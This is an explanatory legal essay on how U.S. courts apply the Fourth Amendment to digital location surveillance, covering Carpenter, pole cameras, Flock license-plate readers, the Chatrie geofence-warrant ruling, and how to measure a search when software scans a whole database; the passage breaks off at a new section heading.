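The Supreme Court ruled on phone location records six years after *Jones*. Police had arrested four men suspected of robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Detroit. According to the UNC School of Government's case summary, *Carpenter v. United States*, one of them admitted to a string of robberies across Michigan and Ohio, named 15 accomplices and handed over some of their phone numbers. Prosecutors then obtained court orders for Timothy Carpenter's phone records under the federal Stored Communications Act. The Act required them to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation, a lower standard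 than the probable cause needed for a warrant.

Whenever a phone connects to a network, the phone company logs the time and the antenna, or cell site. MetroPCS turned over 127 days of these records for Carpenter's phone. The orders also required seven days of records from Sprint, which produced two. Together the companies supplied 12,898 location points, an average of 101 a day. An FBI agent used the points to make maps showing the phone near four of the robberies. Carpenter was sentenced to more than 100 years in prison.

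In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government had conducted a search by obtaining phone location records and generally needed a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, adopted the view of five justices in *Jones* that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements." He considered phone records more revealing than a car tracker, because people leave their cars but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters.

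Roberts also stressed that the records let the police reconstruct where a person has been. With a GPS device, the police must choose a suspect before the tracking starts. Phone companies log the location of every phone, about 400 million devices in the United States, so the police can choose a suspect afterwards. The cost argument alone could not have decided the case, since the Court had refused in *Knotts* to treat efficiency as a constitutional problem.

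The government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, since the phone companies held the records. Roberts declined to apply it, partly because a log of someone's movements reveals far more than the dialed numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* or the bank records in *Miller*. He also reasoned that phone users do not really choose to share the log, because a phone creates it automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one.

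Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, saw no good reason to treat location logs differently from other business records. He thought bank and telephone records could reveal more about a person than a rough location could. The point has some force, because each record placed Carpenter only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Roberts's second reason is a better reply to it than his first, although people can hardly avoid having a bank account either.

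The majority called its decision narrow. It covered records spanning seven days or more and left shorter periods undecided, though *Chatrie* extended the rule to them in 2026. Roberts also declined to rule on live phone tracking, "tower dumps" (lists of every phone that connected to one antenna), and ordinary surveillance tools such as security cameras. Police could still get records without a warrant in an emergency.

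The ruling did not help Carpenter much. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit upheld the use of the evidence because the FBI had relied in good faith on the statute, though the court later sent the case back for resentencing.

### Whether lawful observations can add up to a search

*Carpenter* drew on the mosaic theory, which holds that many observations can together amount to a search even if none of them would alone. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had applied the theory to Jones's case in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see one of Jones's trips, but nobody would see a month of them. He gave the example of a woman whose visit to a gynecologist reveals little until she goes to a baby-supply store a few weeks later.

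The theory departs from the usual method, in which a judge asks whether each step was a search. Under the usual method, an officer who lawfully holds a thousand harmless records can connect them without searching anyone. The theory matters for software because much of what software does is combine records.

In a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Orin Kerr argued that the theory gives no clear point at which surveillance becomes a search. Courts would have to decide how many days are too many, which techniques count, whether to add GPS data to camera footage, and whether to start counting again after a pause. Officers would also have trouble knowing whether their surveillance had already become a search.

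The Supreme Court raised a similar objection to the government's position in *Chatrie*. Government lawyers wanted police to be able to obtain a few hours of phone location data without it counting as a search. In a footnote, Justice Elena Kagan asked whether an officer could then request data from 6 a.m. to noon, and afterwards from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. She set no threshold, so obtaining any amount of the data is a search.

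That solution works for phones, since even one record might show that a person was at home. It is harder to apply to street cameras, because almost everyone accepts that one photograph of a passing car is not a search. A court that wants to protect drivers therefore has to decide when the pictures add up to a search, or say that looking through the collection is different from taking the pictures.

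### Aircraft over Baltimore and cameras on poles

The Fourth Circuit took the second approach in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore had hired a company to fly planes that photographed about 90 percent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. The company stored the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, but police could follow a dot backwards or forwards in time from a crime scene and combine its route with other evidence to identify the person.

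By the time the full court ruled, the city had ended the program because of its mixed results but still had some of the images. A closely divided court found that the activists who had sued were likely to win. The majority held that police conducted a search when they accessed the images, reasoning that residents expect security cameras, and perhaps an officer following them for a while, but not a record of everyone's daytime movements for 45 days. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson argued in dissent that courts should give cities room to experiment with ways of reducing crime.

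Cameras that watch one place have divided judges even more. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), federal agents without a warrant used three cameras on utility poles to record the outside of Travis Tuggle's home in Illinois for about 18 months. The cameras ran day and night, and agents could zoom in remotely. They recorded more than 100 apparent deliveries of methamphetamine. The Seventh Circuit held that this was not a search, because a passerby could have seen the same things and the fixed cameras did not follow Tuggle anywhere else. The judges were uneasy about the result but thought the Supreme Court or Congress should change the rule, and they left Tuggle's 30-year sentence in place.

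In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the First Circuit split three to three on whether agents had conducted a search by watching a house in Springfield, Massachusetts, with a pole camera for eight months. All six judges still reversed the trial judge's decision to exclude the footage, because those who thought there had been a search also thought the agents had acted in good faith. In 2021, Colorado's highest court had found that police conducted a search when they watched a home for more than three months with a camera that could see over a privacy fence.

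The cost argument helps Tuggle more than the Seventh Circuit allowed. No officer could have stood outside his house for 18 months without being noticed, and someone who sees every visitor to a home learns a great deal about the people in it. But *Carpenter* protects the whole of a person's movements, which a camera aimed at one house does not record. As a result, imprecise records of a person's movements around a city received more protection than clear video of the outside of a home.

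### License-plate readers

License-plate readers fall somewhere between the planes and the pole cameras. Each photographs passing cars at a single spot, and software reads the plates and stores them with the time and place in a searchable database. Police can ask for an alert when a particular car passes, or look up where it has been. Cameras from Flock Safety, the largest supplier, also record a car's make, color and details such as roof racks, so an officer can search without knowing the plate.

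Flock operates about 120,000 license plate cameras nationwide, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety's License Plate Camera* cites an advocacy group's count of more than 5,000 cities and towns that have them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in 2025 that it had obtained records of more than 12 million Flock searches, roughly 36,000 a day, by over 3,900 law enforcement agencies between December 2024 and October 2025.

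The amount of data police get from these cameras varies widely. An Ohio federal ruling, excerpted in the blog post *N.D.Ohio*, collected figures from earlier cases. Police had received two images in one case, about two dozen over ten weeks in another, and 106 results from 33 locations over four and a half months in a third. In a Virginia case, a single Flock query returned 2,500 results, the most the system allows. The Ohio judge admitted the evidence but warned that police who use such powerful tools without a warrant put their evidence at risk.

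The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had given a similar warning in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). Police had tracked a suspected heroin dealer with four license plate readers on the two bridges to Cape Cod. The court accepted the mosaic theory and reasoned that enough cameras in enough places would invade privacy. But these cameras showed only when the suspect had crossed the bridges, so the court found no search and allowed the evidence.

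Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city over its cameras, and the main issue became how many cameras are enough to count as a search. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia described 176 Flock cameras, grouped in 75 clusters. In about four and a half months they photographed Schmidt's car some 475 times and Arrington's 325 times. Police had never looked up either car except in connection with the lawsuit. The city generally keeps the images for 21 days, down from 30 before a new state law took effect in July 2025. That law also stops Norfolk from sharing the data with police outside Virginia.

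The judge ruled for the city in January. He found that the residents could sue over the collection of their data, but that taking the pictures was not a search. He also concluded that police could not reconstruct the whole of anyone's movements by searching the database. The cameras caught each plaintiff two to three times a day on average, compared with 101 phone records a day in *Carpenter*. He accepted that a denser network might cross the line at some point, but ruled that Norfolk's did "not today."

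The judge also relied on the length of the city's roads, more than nine million feet (about 1,700 miles), or one camera cluster for every 23 miles. That average understates how often drivers pass a camera, because police put the cameras at busy intersections, highway ramps and the main ways into the city. The daily sightings are a better measure. On days when the cameras caught a plaintiff more than once, the pictures were on average 45 to 50 minutes and about three miles apart. They would show a commute or a regular weekly trip, but would usually miss what the driver did between pictures.

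### Plate readers after *Chatrie*

In *Chatrie*, decided five months after the Norfolk ruling, Kagan gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not control the case. The beeper in *Knotts* was rudimentary, while Google's location data let police look up anyone's past movements. The beeper also tracked a car only on public roads, while people carry their phones indoors. The first reason favors drivers in the plate camera cases, because a plate database also lets police look up anyone's past movements, but the second favors the police, because the cameras record only the road.

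In October, Judge Sara Hill became the first federal judge to rule that a search of Flock data had violated the Fourth Amendment, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). The case, *United States v. Kyle*, began in May, when Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz saw Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signaling. He looked the car up in Flock's national database because it had a California plate (Smalley, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, 2026). He found more than 50 sightings in several states over a month, stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

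Hill excluded the drugs. She accepted that plate data is less detailed than phone data, but objected to a system that records every passing car and provides the results "on demand." She answered the argument about public roads by pointing out that phones also move through public places where people can see their owners. That reply is incomplete because the *Chatrie* majority relied on the fact that phones go into private places too.

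The ruling has other limits. Hill also found that Alaniz had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop, which gave her a separate reason to exclude the drugs. *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026) notes that a search returning fewer sightings from a smaller area might have led to a different result. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and several have disagreed. *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants* (Frank, 2026) reports an Ohio ruling that police need no warrant for the data. In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis refused to exclude plate-reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and applied the rule from *Knotts*.

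| Case | What the police used | What it recorded | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone company records | About 101 locations a day for 127 days | Yes |
| *McCarthy* (2020) | Four plate readers | Crossings of two bridges | No |
| *Beautiful Struggle* (2021) | Camera planes | Most of Baltimore by day, stored for 45 days | Yes, when police accessed the images |
| *Tuggle* (2021) | Three pole cameras | The outside of one home for 18 months | No |
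| *Moore-Bush* (2022) | One pole camera | The outside of one home for eight months | Judges split 3–3 |
| *Schmidt* (2026) | 176 plate readers | Two to three sightings a day, stored for 21 days | No |
| *Kyle* (2026) | National plate-reader databases | More than 50 sightings in a month | Yes |

The biggest legal difference between the Norfolk and Oklahoma cases is that Hill, unlike the Norfolk judge, could rely on *Chatrie*. The number of sightings does not explain why the rulings differ. At two or three a day, a full 21-day record of a Norfolk plaintiff would contain about 40 to 60 sightings, about as many as Kyle's. Kyle's sightings covered several states, so they showed long trips but were probably further apart.

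Appeals courts could narrow the disagreement. MacLean and Zwillinger listed three appeals pending as of October: the Norfolk case in the Fourth Circuit, a challenge to the Illinois state police network in the Seventh, and Brownlee's case in the Fifth. Jones (2026) reported in *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights* that Brownlee was convicted in connection with five armed robberies in North Texas, and that police had used Flock cameras to track him.

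The drivers' prospects depend partly on each court's earlier decisions. Drivers in Norfolk can cite *Beautiful Struggle*, while those in Illinois have to distinguish *Tuggle*. Brownlee faces *United States v. Porter*, in which Judge Jerry Smith (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit in March that the police's use of a plate reader was not a search. Brownlee can argue that *Chatrie* has since changed the law.

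Kerr thinks the only coherent choices for courts are to treat the use of these cameras as always a search or as never one on public roads, according to *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Stanford Law School's summary of his recent lecture. If the rule depended on the number of cameras, he argues, a town could stay just below the limit. His warning fits the Norfolk ruling, because a city could keep its own network small and still search the cameras of thousands of others unless a statute prevented it, as in Virginia.

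Under a narrower version of the first choice, courts would not have to count cameras. They could treat looking up a car's stored history as a search, while leaving police free to photograph traffic and receive alerts about stolen cars. *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* (Wheeler, 2026) also distinguishes stored records from live alerts. Wheeler works with police departments and was an expert witness for the Norfolk plaintiffs. The Fourth Circuit made much the same distinction in the Baltimore case, when it held that police conducted a search by accessing the images.

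Such a rule would require a warrant even when a town's two cameras had recorded a car only once, which seems excessive. But police who already have a suspect could often get one. The confession in *Carpenter* might well have supported a warrant. Alaniz had only a lane change and an out-of-state plate, so the rule would have stopped him from looking up Kyle's month of travel. To adopt it, an appeals court would have to decide that *Knotts* no longer protects police who look up where a car has been on public roads.

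## Geofence warrants at the Supreme Court

With a geofence warrant, police ask a company whose phones were in a given place at a given time. It is a kind of reverse warrant, which starts from a place, a time or a search term instead of a named suspect. The deputy in the Oklahoma case, by contrast, started with a car and looked up where it had been. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain phone location data with a geofence warrant, even if the data covers only two hours. The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid. By the time of the ruling, Google, the main source of such data, had stopped storing it.

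### The robbery and the three steps

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000. When she said she could not get that much, he showed a gun, made the manager open a safe, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and security cameras showed that he had come from the corner of the church next door and seemed to be talking on a cell phone. Police had learned nothing more about him by June 14, when they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's records.

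Those records came from Location History, a service that more than 500 million people had turned on. It used GPS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cell antennas to log a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. It kept running while the phone was idle, and even after the user deleted the app they had used to turn it on.

Detective Joshua Hylton, who prepared the warrant, drew a circle with a 150-meter radius around the credit union. The circle covered about 17 acres, including the church. The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement as these requests multiplied.

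| Step | Period covered | Area covered | Users | What Google supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | Inside the circle | 19 | Times and locations, without names |
| Two | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | Anywhere | 9 | Times and locations, without names |
| Three | No new location data | No new location data | 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers |

The first step returned 209 location points, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025). The police chose nine users to follow outside the circle, and then three to identify. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area immediately afterwards.

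The list of users shrank at each step, but the police learned more about each person who stayed on it. The data at the second step was also only weakly anonymous, because a track that ends at a house can point to the people who live there.

### From one warrant to more than 11,000

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber received them too, but Google was the only company known to respond. Nobody knows how often the warrants led police to the right person.

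In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. It told the justices that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. Police who have a suspect can still get a warrant for that person's phone, but they can no longer find out from Google which Location History users were near a crime scene. The Supreme Court ruled nearly a year after police lost their main source of geofence data. The Congressional Research Service notes that police may still seek such data from other companies.

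### How the lower courts ruled

The trial judge found in 2022 that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. Chatrie pleaded guilty, kept his right to appeal, and received 141 months in prison.

In July 2024 a panel of the Fourth Circuit upheld the result for a different reason. Judge Julius Richardson wrote that the police had not conducted a search, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of his data to Google. Judge James Wynn dissented, warning that geofence warrants threaten journalists' ability to gather information confidentially, according to *United States v. Chatrie* (2023), a page on the case by the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group. Police could draw a circle around a meeting place and find out who had met a reporter there.

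The full Fourth Circuit (2025) then affirmed the conviction in one sentence, with separate opinions. The judges split seven to seven on whether the police had conducted a search. Chief Judge Albert Diaz relied only on good faith and declined to make "grand constitutional pronouncements merely because we can."

Chatrie asked the Supreme Court to review both the search and the good-faith ruling, but the justices agreed to consider only whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment. The government argued that the police had not needed a warrant and had obtained one only as a precaution. If the Court had accepted that argument, officers in later cases could have gone without a warrant.

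### Why two hours of data is enough

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a five-justice majority that included Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She started from *Carpenter*, which had protected seven days or more of phone company records, and argued that Location History was more revealing on every measure. It recorded a position about 720 times a day, against 101 for Carpenter's phone. It placed a person within about 20 meters, an area some 250 times smaller than the smallest sector in Carpenter's records. It could also estimate height, so it could distinguish a doctor's office on the first floor from an apartment on the tenth.

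Kagan also wrote that few phone customers know their carrier keeps location records, and hardly any would try to retrieve them. Google's users, by contrast, looked up where they had eaten two weeks earlier or how far they had walked, and could edit the entries. She thought a person would reasonably regard such a journal as his own, like emails, photographs or a calendar, even though Google stored it.

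The government's main argument was that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer can be private. Police can draw a geofence around such a place, or around a political rally, and see who came. She added that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much officers find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the agents in *Katz* conducted a search even though they recorded just 18 minutes of conversation.

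The government's lawyer also conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but argued that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether police have searched cannot depend on what they find.

Kagan's most important argument about automated searching concerns the database itself. Officers who follow a suspect for two hours have to decide whom to follow before they know what will happen, and they may learn nothing useful. With Location History, they can wait until after the crime and then choose the two hours that matter from a record of the user's movements. Kagan considered this choice a benefit to the police rather than a limit on their power. She worried that the government could reach all of a user's movements, which gave it "a virtual panopticon."

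This is a good answer to the claim that a small result means a small intrusion. The police got 209 points from step one because they already knew which 209 they wanted. But by this reasoning, an hour of data and a year of data count the same, since both come from the same database. If every request is a search, only the rules on warrants can distinguish a narrow request from a sweeping one, and the majority did not apply those rules to Chatrie's warrant.

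### Why turning a feature on is not sharing

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. Unlike the records in *Carpenter*, Location History is collected only if users turn it on. Only about a third of Google's account holders had done so, which the government took as proof that people don't need it.

Kagan did not think this choice amounted to sharing in the ordinary sense. Google prompted people to turn the service on when they opened an account, set up an Android phone or installed an app, and it often warned Android users that the phone would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the government might get the data. She also thought the one-third figure was too low, since it seemed to count millions of account holders in countries where collecting Location History is illegal.

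She objected more broadly that the government's test would be unworkable. The government's lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of account holders had turned the service on. Under that test, a user could lose constitutional protection when a feature became less popular, and neither users nor police could tell in advance which features were protected. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice, including sending a Gmail message or saving a picture to Google Photos.

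*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government on this point, arguing that Chatrie lost his protection by choosing to turn the service on. But Kerr urged the justices not to rely on the short period or the missing names in deciding whether the police had searched. The majority rejected his argument about Chatrie's choice but agreed with him about the short period.

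### Gorsuch's property route

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search, making the vote six to three, but he would have abandoned the privacy test. He asked instead whether Location History was one of Chatrie's "papers" or "effects," and whether the government had searched it.

Gorsuch concluded that Chatrie's location data was an "effect" under the Fourth Amendment, a word that in the eighteenth century meant almost any personal property. Google's agreement called the data the user's information. Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it, and Google promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Virginia's computer crime law describes computer data as property, and more than half the states treat digital records that way, according to a brief Gorsuch cited. Google's right to use the data did not change this, just as a driver who gives his keys to a parking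 valet still owns the car.

In Gorsuch's view, the search began at step one, when the government compelled Google to "rummage" through the data, because officials cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by making a private company search on their behalf. Lower courts have disagreed about how much Google searched at that step, when it checked every account.

He asked the majority two questions that are hard to answer. The first was why police invade a man's privacy by tracking him digitally for an hour or two when an officer may follow him for that long without a warrant. The second was why people count as sharing their bank records with a bank but not their location with Google. Kagan can answer the first, because no officer was watching the credit union before the robbery and the police recreated the scene 25 days later, but she has less to say about the second.

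The property approach has its own weakness because it depends partly on contract terms and state law. A company could rewrite its agreement to claim ownership of the data, and users would probably accept it without reading it. Gorsuch relied on several sources of property law, so one clause might not settle the matter, but his protection would be less secure than Kagan's where a user has no right to edit or delete a record. It also could not easily cover the phone company records in *Carpenter*, which customers do not manage.

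No other justice joined him. In *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Harper (2026) regretted that the other conservative justices had passed up the chance to improve Fourth Amendment law.

### The dissents

Justice Samuel Alito thought the Court should not have decided the case. The Fourth Circuit had already ruled that the officers acted in good faith, and the majority left that ruling in place. Google had also ended the procedure. He argued that the majority was therefore giving an advisory opinion on an obsolete technique. Justice Clarence Thomas joined this part of the dissent.

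Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit was free to reconsider good faith, so Chatrie could still win. She also cited *Leon*, which allows courts to decide the constitutional question before good faith in order to guide officers. Her second reply is stronger, because if courts always stopped at good faith, officers could use a new technique for years without any judge deciding whether it was lawful. That nearly happened here, since Google answered thousands of these warrants before the Supreme Court considered one.

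On the constitutional question, Alito compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a customer's road trips and uses it to develop its business. Under nineteenth-century law, the customer could not have objected to a grand jury subpoena for the record. In response to the property argument, Alito said that the police got only a spreadsheet of facts that Google had drawn from Chatrie's files, and that nobody owns the facts about where he was. He reasoned that if Chatrie had written a private memoir, the police could have asked its proofreader whether he was at the credit union.

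The proofreader is a poor comparison, because police who question him ask for what he remembers. Here the government compelled Google to go back into stored records and extract the answer. If officers ordered the proofreader to open the memoir and copy out the page about the robbery, the case for calling that a search would be much stronger.

Alito distinguished *Carpenter* because the records covered less time, the credit union was a public place, and Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan disputed the point about public places, since the circle included a church and the data from the second step showed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Alito answered that Chatrie could not claim other people's rights, and that if the police had tracked Chatrie himself into a private place, a judge could exclude that part of the data and keep the rest.

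His strongest criticism is that the majority drew no clear boundary around its new rule. Bank and card records can show that someone has visited a psychiatrist or donated to a church, yet *Miller* still lets police obtain them without a warrant. He also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches, Venmo payments and the location data that comes with a mobile payment. Kagan limited her holding to phone location information, but she compared it to emails, photographs and calendars, so her reasoning would seem to protect those as well. It also gives defendants a fair argument that their search histories are protected.

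Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Alito's arguments based on the privacy test and *Carpenter*, but not his complaint that the Court should have refused the case. In her own one-paragraph dissent, she wrote that she did not disagree with *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie could not expect privacy in public movements that he had voluntarily disclosed to Google.

### What the warrant left to the police

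The Court held that the police had conducted a search, but because they had a warrant, the search could still have been lawful. The justices left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements at each step.

The government argued that there was probable cause because Google probably had information that would help solve the robbery. Chatrie compared the first step to a general warrant. Police had seen a man with a phone but did not know whether he used Google, and by the government's figure only about a third of account holders had turned on Location History. If the warrant had sought only the robber, a magistrate might have put the chance of finding him at one in three or lower. But the application also sought possible accomplices and witnesses, and Google was probably more likely to have data on someone who had seen something useful.

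The later steps are harder to defend. The warrant stated that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew about the crime, but it did not require them to narrow the list or specify how. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that this made at least the second and third steps unlawful. The officers first asked for the wider data and the account information of all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted.

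The Court decided *Katz* on the same objection, that no magistrate had set the limits of the search. In Chatrie's case, Google set them. It had no duty to protect users from an excessive request, and another company might not have objected.

The police could have returned to the magistrate after step one, shown what the anonymous data revealed, and explained why they wanted to follow nine people further. They had already waited 25 days to apply, so another application would hardly have hurt the investigation. This weakens one defense of the warrant, that no magistrate could have known on June 14 which of the 19 tracks would look suspicious, a difficulty similar to one Kerr raised about conditions on computer searches. In his brief, Kerr defended the first step as sufficiently limited in time and space but thought it unclear whether the second was lawful.

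### The case on remand

The Supreme Court also left the Fourth Circuit to reconsider whether the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Alito put Chatrie's chances at "virtually zero," noting that the Supreme Court had never given guidance on warrants for location data held by a company. EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered* quotes Diaz making a similar point, that no court had ruled on whether geofence warrants were lawful when Detective Hylton applied for this one. Chatrie could still argue that the warrant was so open-ended at the later steps that no reasonable officer would have relied on it, but most of the Fourth Circuit judges who thought the police had conducted a search still accepted that they had acted in good faith.

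The answer matters a great deal to Chatrie. Alito noted that the evidence traceable to the Google data might include a gun matching the one in the robbery, nearly $100,000 in cash with bands the teller had signed, and Chatrie's confession.

The parties have asked the Fourth Circuit to examine the warrant itself, and Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors want the court to find it too broad. In October 2026 the court scheduled argument after receiving a supplemental brief, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). A ruling on good faith alone would again leave open what a valid geofence warrant must contain.

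Lower courts disagree about whether the Supreme Court's decision extends to license-plate cameras, and it has so far made little difference to phone searches at the border. It could matter more for tower dumps, the lists of phones that connected to one antenna, which *Carpenter* did not rule on. Kagan's holding covers phone company records as well as Google's, for any length of time, so the government would struggle to argue that requesting a tower dump is not a search. If it is a search, police would need a warrant except in an emergency, and would face the questions that the Fourth Circuit has yet to answer about people who were merely nearby. Google's change in July 2025 does not affect these requests, because phone companies keep their own records.

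## How much is searched when software scans a whole database

Google had no list of the phones that had been near the credit union in Midlothian, so its software first had to check every account with Location History turned on, more than 500 million, to find the 19 inside the circle. Under *Chatrie*, police conduct a search when they obtain the results, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether they had also searched everyone else in the database. The defendant's comparison of that first step to a general warrant depends on the answer.

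The size of a search can decide a case because, as Kerr notes in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, a search without limits is unlawful even with a warrant.

### One request, measured three ways

Kerr asks whether courts should measure a scan by the size of the database, by the filter setting (what officials told the software to look for) or by the output. Each measure leads to a different legal conclusion about the request in Chatrie's case.

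If every account the software scans counts as searched, the police searched more than 500 million accounts. Only about one in 26 million was inside the circle, and the police had no reason to suspect the rest. No magistrate could find probable cause for a search that broad, so the request would amount to a general warrant. A smaller circle would not help, because Google's software would still have to check every account.

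If the output is the measure of a search, the police searched 19 people. The Fourth Circuit panel that ruled against Chatrie in 2024 used this measure, considering only the data the police received. After *Chatrie*, receiving that data is a search, so the police would need a warrant. But if nobody had been inside the circle, they would not have needed one, even though they had made the same request to Google. This result is hard to reconcile with Kagan's statement that a search does not depend on what it finds.

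If the filter settings define the search, the police searched one circular area over a one-hour period, however many phones Google returned. A warrant can describe that search, and a magistrate can refuse a request that is too broad. Kerr prefers this measure. He would also count what can be inferred from the results, such as the identity of an unnamed user whose location track ends at a particular house.

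| What counts | What the police searched | Legal result | If Google had found no phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the database | More than 500 million accounts | A general warrant, unlawful even with a judge's approval | The same |
| Filter setting | One 150-meter circle for one hour | A limited search that a valid warrant can authorize | The same |
| Output | 19 users' data | A search of 19 people, who may each be able to object | No search |

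### The court that counted every account

In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, measured the search by the size of the database. The case is unrelated to the earlier *Smith* cases about dialed numbers and a phone at Newark airport. On February 5, 2018, a man attacked a mail driver with pepper spray and a handgun behind the post office in Lake Cormorant, Mississippi, and took mailbags holding $60,706. Video showed him with a hand to his ear, as if he were on a phone. Nine months later, postal inspectors still had no suspects, and they obtained a geofence warrant covering about 24 acres for one hour.

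Google checked 592 million accounts and found three devices within the warrant's limits. The warrant called for "further legal process" before the inspectors got more data about those devices. The inspectors took this to mean another request to Google and never went back to the magistrate. Two of the accounts led them to Jamarr Smith and Gilbert McThunel, and Smith's phone records and Facebook friends led them to a third man, Thomas Ayodele. A jury convicted all three, and they received sentences of 121 to 136 months.

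Judge Carolyn King wrote that the inspectors had no idea whom they were looking for and could get their data only if Google searched all 592 million accounts. She accepted that the results might be narrow but thought the search was broad. The Fifth Circuit therefore held that geofence warrants are "general warrants categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment."

King called the Fourth Circuit panel's focus on the output "breathtaking." In her view, it would let the police have a company do their searching and apply for a warrant only if the company found something. She also cited the law professor Stephen Henderson's argument that if probable cause requires only that a database probably contains evidence of a crime, a bigger database is always better for the police. A prosecutor who was sure that some customer of a bank was evading tax could then read every customer's records.

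The court still allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception, because the inspectors had consulted other agencies and federal prosecutors about a technique that was new to them. Everything that connected the three men to the robbery came from the geofence data, so the prosecution would probably have collapsed without it. In a separate opinion, Judge James Ho acknowledged that the robbers would probably have escaped without the technology, but wrote that "hamstringing the government is the whole point of our Constitution."

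*Chatrie* agrees with *Smith* that obtaining the data is a search, but it neither adopts nor rejects the general-warrant ruling.

### Kerr's answer to *Smith*

Kerr (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants*, called the ruling astonishing. His main objection, repeated in his brief in *Chatrie*, is that only information exposed to human observation counts as searched. The software checked each account and moved on when it found no match. Kerr compares this to trying a key in a lock that it doesn't fit, which reveals nothing about the room behind the door. He also cites a drug dog that sniffs a bag and does not alert.

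Kerr adds that Google checked as many accounts as it did because it stored location records by account. If it had sorted them by place, its software could have gone straight to the records for the circle, and the police would have received data on the same 19 phones. The warrant is unconstitutional under the Fifth Circuit's approach, but it might not have been with that arrangement. Kerr's argument is persuasive because the rights of 500 million people should not depend on how Google organized its data.

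King's objection that the warrant named no suspect is weaker. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's office for photographs that might identify protesters. The police had reason to think the office held evidence but did not yet know whom it would show. Kerr also points out that in earlier cases about hidden microphones and beepers, the Supreme Court refused to rule out warrants for a technique entirely and instead asked for limits, such as a fixed time period.

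Chatrie also made a narrower argument, based on the output, that the police needed probable cause for each phone. He relied on *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), which held that officers with a warrant to search a bar could not search every customer there. Kerr replies that learning which phones were inside the circle is like walking into the bar and seeing who is there.

Henderson's objection is harder to answer. A filter limited to one place and one hour stops a prosecutor from reading a whole bank's records, but it makes the police less likely to find anything. Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's geofence policy, told Kerr that the warrants were not "much more than investigative lottery tickets." Kerr concedes in a footnote that Chatrie could have used this to argue that his warrant lacked probable cause. Anyone who defends geofence warrants as small searches has to accept that many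 may have been too speculative to approve.

### When software acts on what it reads

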